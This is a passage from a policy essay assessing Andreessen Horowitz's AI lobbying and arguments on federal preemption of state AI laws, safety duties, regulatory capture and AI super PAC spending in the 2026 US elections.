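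Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) are more cautious in the firm's next essay on the subject, *The Evidence Gap*. They complain that judges "almost never have the data" to apply *Pike* well, and ask whether $3 of cost for every $1 of benefit would be clearly excessive if $2 isn't. They propose that every state AI bill carry an estimate of its costs and benefits, that states review the results every six to twelve months, and that companies report compliance costs anonymously. They acknowledge that better evidence could help defend good laws as well as defeat bad ones. Their proposal for the White House's regulatory review office is less balanced, because it would analyse the state laws that the attorney general or commerce secretary had picked out as possibly too burdensome. If the evidence is as thin as they say, the firm's earlier confidence that costs substantially outweigh benefits was premature.

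Colorado's AI Act might have been a test case. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, in which a16z has invested, challenged the act partly on Dormant Commerce Clause grounds, and the Justice Department also sued. Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter replacement in May, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Polis had wanted to change the act well before they were filed.

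In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comment on a policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt parts of laws like Colorado's original act. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

### Congress starts to write a standard

In recommendations published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would keep their traditional police powers and their control of zoning. The four-page document also covers children, data centres, copyright, censorship and retraining for workers, but contains few proposals about how companies develop models. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the document thin on details. McCune thought the criticism was somewhat fair but said the details were Congress's job.

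In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use and deployment. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on watermarking. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

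The draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks much like those SB 53 requires, with liability of up to $1 million per day for violations. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules. The charge that Congress would replace state protections with nothing was accurate about the moratorium but not about this draft.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the draft would turn the current floor on state law into a federal ceiling. States could not have responded to a new danger in model development until the three years ran out. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. He thought state laws already did far more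 than the draft on child safety and consumer protection. Many of those laws concern use, so the draft might have spared them, although use could be hard to separate from development. When one company both trains a chatbot and offers it to the public, a rule about how the chatbot must respond to a suicidal user could count as regulating either activity.

State-level opposition to preemption is also bipartisan. The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress* reports that nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a letter, written by a South Carolina Republican, against curtailing state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, insisted on his state's right to act.

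Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is more limited. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves generally applicable law, rules for companies that deploy AI, and protections for minors. On 19 November Trahan went further, calling for "floor preemption", under which any state law more protective than the federal one would stand.

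Meanwhile the White House had turned to voluntary measures. In September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On 29 September, Lau and colleagues report, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI joined Trump in signing an accord on frontier safety. The companies promised internal controls, oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The accord overrides no state law. It also resembles an arrangement McCune had warned about. In April he said that letting the ten biggest labs devise their own benchmarks would allow them to shape the rules against newcomers.

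| Attempt | State law it would override | What it would put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific law, for ten years and later five | Nothing |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; it relies on lawsuits and funding | No safety duties |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws that impose "undue burdens" | A light national standard, mostly unspecified |
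| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Safety frameworks, audits and whistleblower protection |
| FRONTIER Act with Trahan's floor | Only laws less protective than the federal one | A federal minimum that states may exceed |
| Accord, September 2026 | None | Voluntary controls and outside auditors |

### McCune's forecast and the new Congress

In April 2026 McCune said that a federal law would pass. He compared legislating to big-wave surfing, in which a well-prepared team still has to wait for the right swell, and thought the right conditions were fast approaching. He said a law could "certainly" pass by the end of the year, but he wouldn't be surprised if it took another two years.

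By early December Congress had passed no such law, and the time allowed by the optimistic half of the forecast had almost run out, though the other half allows until spring 2028. The forecast is so wide that it would be hard to get wrong, but McCune misjudged the direction of the politics. He described a negotiation in which a Republican Congress worked out the details of a Republican president's outline, but in November the Democrats won both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put their majorities at 56–44 in the Senate and at least 259–173 in the House. They cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

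Democrats still can't legislate alone, because they need four Republican senators to reach the sixty votes that end a filibuster, and they need Trump's signature. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to push Congress towards light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would have to win over about 31 more House members and 11 more senators. The most likely result may be no federal law, which would leave the state laws in place. Democrats also gained six governorships in November, so state rules could well multiply in the meantime.

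### Many rulebooks, or any safety duties?

McCune doesn't want a federal law containing SB 53's duties, even if it barred states from adding their own and so gave him a single rulebook. When he criticised SB 53-style duties in April, he was talking about a federal bill, and Perault added that the firm would "strongly oppose" them. The patchwork of state laws therefore can't be their whole objection.

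McCune and a16z accept some federal duties. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would require parental controls and crisis protocols for minors. It would also require developers of the more powerful base models to publish "AI model facts" stating who built the model, when it was released, what period its training data covers, and its intended uses, languages and licence terms. McCune thinks it is fairly uncontroversial to make the government's AI testing centre permanent, and the roadmap suggests that a federal office could test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a biological attack or evading human control.

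Much of that list is already in the basic report that SB 53 requires from every frontier developer, including those with little revenue. a16z accepts those disclosures, but its roadmap omits the published safety framework, the main duty that SB 53 places only on large companies. It also omits incident reporting and whistleblower protection. These choices are better explained by an objection to making developers document and manage severe risks in advance, whichever government requires it, than by concern for five-person startups. The firm could defend that position by arguing that safety frameworks don't work, or that Congress would later extend them to smaller companies, but neither argument depends on how many states make rules.

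Obernolte and Trahan's proposals make it fairly easy to tell the two objections apart. The June draft offered a single set of rules for model development that included safety duties, while Trahan's floor would keep the duties and let states add more. Someone who mainly feared the patchwork should have welcomed the June draft as an improvement. McCune's remarks from two months earlier suggest that he would have wanted its preemption clause without most of the duties.

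## Regulatory capture and political money

McCune's case against safety duties depends partly on who would write them. In a16z's April 2026 discussion, he described how he thinks capture would happen. The ten biggest AI labs would draw up benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities or safety, and a regulator such as the Commerce Department would approve them. A startup would then have to pass tests designed by its rivals, who have every reason to choose tests that their own models pass easily and that are expensive for a newcomer to run.

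McCune said that financial services already do this a lot. American stockbrokers, for example, answer to an industry body called FINRA, which writes rules for the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve. The example is slightly awkward for him because he also presents financial regulation as the model for a federal AI law.

### When a test counts as a licence

McCune uses "licensing regime" to mean a system in which a new agency must approve each model before its release. Perault uses "licensing" more broadly. He would include a law that forbids frontier developers to release a model that scores too low on a benchmark published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, because developers would need the government's permission. He trusts CAISI to produce a workable test now, but he expects that if every release had to pass through one body,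 a few companies would gradually shape the test to suit themselves.

He objects to some voluntary schemes for a similar reason. These schemes would give a developer some protection from lawsuits if it earns a certificate from an approved verifier. If two companies sold similar medical chatbots and only one could afford the certificate, a hospital would probably buy from that company, and an injured patient would find the other easier to sue. Perault admits that "licensing" is probably not exactly the right term for this.

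He is right about mandatory scores, since a developer that can't release a model without passing a government test effectively needs a license. His argument is weaker for voluntary scores, because the uncertified company could still sell its chatbot with the same liability it has today, and would be worse off only relative to its competitor. That could still harm competition, but making certification cheap would solve much of the problem. Perault himself suggests something close to this, with a range of affordable benchmarks and customers deciding which results they trust. However, developers could then choose whichever benchmark gives them the best results.

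Supporters of safety laws answer that legislators can exempt newcomers from the expensive duties, as Encode AI and Wiener argued for the California bills. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes a model's release depend on a test score, so neither contains the mechanism McCune describes. His theory also predicts that the largest labs will favour safety rules, which fits 2023 better than 2026. Anthropic favours them, and in 2023 Altman proposed a licensing agency. But Google has asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models, and OpenAI's president has put $25 million into a campaign against state AI laws.

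### Does safety money dwarf industry money?

McCune attributes the influence to donors linked to effective altruism, who he claimed on a16z's September 2025 podcast have far outspent the industry. The claim is hard to test as he worded it, because research grants, lobbying and election spending are different activities under different rules. An American charity can fund policy research freely, but it can lobby only within limits and can't campaign for or against candidates.

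He may well be right about research grants. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder (since renamed Coefficient Giving), gave Georgetown University $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. That is more than the two main AI election networks together spent in all the 2026 primaries. But the grant paid for several years of work, much of it on China, computer chips and the technical workforce, so it would be an exaggeration to count all of it as money spent on making people afraid of AI.

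The comparison looks quite different for lobbying. Meta reported spending more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times a16z's total for 2025. Meta's figure covers every subject it lobbied on, from privacy to tax. A charity that uses the standard spending test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying. Advocacy groups that give up the right to tax-deductible donations can spend more, but they would have to spend a great deal to dwarf the industry's spending.

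McCune's claim was wrong about election spending when he made it. Leading the Future, the network that a16z helped fund, had just announced $100 million, and its main rival did not yet exist. But by late June 2026, "pro-safety" committees had spent nearly $28 million, about a quarter more than the $22 million spent by "pro-innovation" committees, according to Fortune (2026), which used Transformer's count. The claim therefore holds, at best, when a decade of grants is compared with a much shorter period of industry campaigning.

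### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future is a super PAC that launched in August 2025. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot legally give to candidates or coordinate with them. McCune talked with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, before the launch, according to a Wikipedia summary that The Washington Times reprinted.

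McCune wrote in a post on X that a16z wanted to support politicians who understand the promise of AI. He said that without the right policies the country would "risk ceding the future of AI", along with its economic strength and national security (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). The network also promised in its press release to oppose people who support policies that "stifle innovation". Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

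Leading the Future was modelled on Fairshake, a super PAC for the crypto industry. By May 2024 a16z had committed $47 million to Fairshake, according to Fortune (2024). That autumn Fairshake helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and crypto sceptic. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake. Leading the Future's early backers included OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity.

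Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later as a counterweight. Like Leading the Future, it has one arm for each party. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that none of it goes to elections. That condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free up money for campaigns. Anthropic's role also complicates McCune's account of an ideological movement outspending the industry, because one of the movement's main political backers is a leading AI company.

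The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act sponsor, who ran for Congress in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept a prominent sponsor of a safety law out of Congress, which may discourage other legislators, but it didn't get a winner who agreed with it. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) observed that the industry's fundraising had made AI a more visible issue for voters.

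### Which totals to believe

Published figures for AI money range from $25 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things.

Leading the Future (2026) filed its January to March accounts with the Federal Election Commission on 15 April. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the filing shows $25 million in receipts, all from a16z and its founders, while Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) attributes the whole sum to the two founders. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million over the full election cycle, according to filings that Stan cites, so this filing probably covers about half of their gifts.

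In April the network announced a much higher total, saying that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The founders' $50 million and Brockman's $25 million account for just over half of that. Other donors and affiliated groups presumably supplied some of the rest, and the total may also have included pledges. If it did, it was too high, because Brockman later told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Adding up the committees' separate filings could also count transfers twice, since Leading the Future passed $13 million to affiliates and other groups in those first three months.

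The largest figure, $250 million, comes from the writer Molly White, who runs a tracker of technology companies' election spending. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives this total for the two industries combined, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) attributes about $170 million of it to crypto. The remaining $80 million is close to the $79 million that Stan reports for AI alone, as expected, because Stan took that number from White's tracker.

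| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $25m | Leading the Future's receipts, January to March 2026 | Axios, Bloomberg Government |
| Over $140m | What the network and its affiliates said they had raised by April 2026 | Axios |
| $50.7m | Spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries | Sledge |
| $79m | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
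| $250m | Crypto and AI spending together | White |

The remaining differences are smaller and don't change the overall picture. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on the Bores race at $21.3 million, while Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. For the Senate race in South Carolina, White counts nearly $4.1 million of AI money behind the Republican candidate and Stan counts $4.8 million. Totals depend on which affiliates are included and on the date of the count, since super PACs report large purchases within a day or two and sometimes amend the reports.

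### The November results

The industry spent more on that South Carolina race than on any other competitive seat in the general election, but its candidate, Darline Graham, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either AI network had backed in the closest contests also lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, although it had also backed some of that night's losers, including a Republican on whom it had spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary.

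The results are weaker evidence against Leading the Future than they look, because almost any group that backed Republicans in close races did badly in the Democratic landslide. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The network had also become cautious by then, spending only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finishing with just over $20 million left. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

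Leading the Future claimed early primary wins in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. Its co-strategist Zac Moffatt then told Fox News that these results had let it expand its support for candidates who want a national AI framework. Laurie Buckhout, whom it supported in North Carolina, got $509,000 of help in her primary but lost in November.

A win rate can also be misleading. Fairshake said after the election that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favourite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, in which small sums spent on near-certain winners reward friendly politicians and improve the record. Leading the Future's preference for safe seats in November would inflate its win rate in the same way. Spending on safe seats buys goodwill, which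 may be worth having, but it doesn't show that voters share the network's view of AI law. Even Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Data centres

McCune has also accused his opponents of manufacturing opposition to the data centres that train and run AI models. In April he said that news reports describe small communities pushing back, but that the opposition is really "a very coordinated national campaign". He did not name the organisers. He agreed that a data centre shouldn't drive up local energy and water prices, and thought the industry had done a poor job of explaining the tax revenue these projects bring.

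In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Hashim, writing the morning after the vote, counted more than 30 restrictions that had passed. Organisation alone is a poor explanation for such a lopsided result, especially since the industry has at least as much money to spend on persuasion, though national groups may well have helped to draft the measures or paid for advertising. McCune's complaint about the industry's messaging probably explains more than his theory of a campaign, and some voters may have heard the case for data centres and disliked it.

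### The case against a16z

Critics make the same charge of capture against the firm, which is rich and well connected but presents itself as the voice of small startups. McCune answers that nobody else speaks for them. That is reasonable but incomplete. A rich firm can represent poorer companies honestly, but whether this one does depends on how it acts when the interests of large and small companies differ.

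Andreessen's history with Meta makes critics doubt that it will. He joined the company's board in 2008, when it was called Facebook, and was a director when he and Horowitz published their attack on incumbents that block newcomers. Meta has also released open-weight models, which startups use and a16z defends. Meta and the startups want the same thing on open-weight models, so it is impossible to tell from a16z's position which of them the firm is serving.

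Perault responds to the broader complaint by saying that a16z sides with large companies only where their interests match those of startups. McCune's attack on benchmarks written by the ten biggest labs supports this, since those labs would gain from such a system. The firm's election spending is weaker support, because Leading the Future depends on money from both a16z's founders and OpenAI's president, and so is unlikely to campaign on issues that divide OpenAI from its smaller competitors.

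*Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), from the watchdog group The Midas Project, surveys 18 of the firm's "most notorious" investments. They include a bot farm that passes off AI-generated advertisements as posts by real people, companion apps linked to suicide, and a platform hosting thousands of deepfake models, 96% of them aimed at identifiable women. a16z could fairly reply that a list of the worst cases is weak evidence about a portfolio of hundreds of companies, and that investors don't run the businesses they fund. But most of these harms come from how AI is used, and the firm says the law should punish harmful uses. Supporting enforcement against companies in its own portfolio would be good evidence that it means this.

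Techdirt made the blunter charge that the founders backed Trump to get access. The firm says it supports friends of startups in either party, and Leading the Future has funded both Democrats and Republicans. a16z did get access, but that doesn't establish the founders' motive, since they could have wanted it to advance policies they had already argued for in public.
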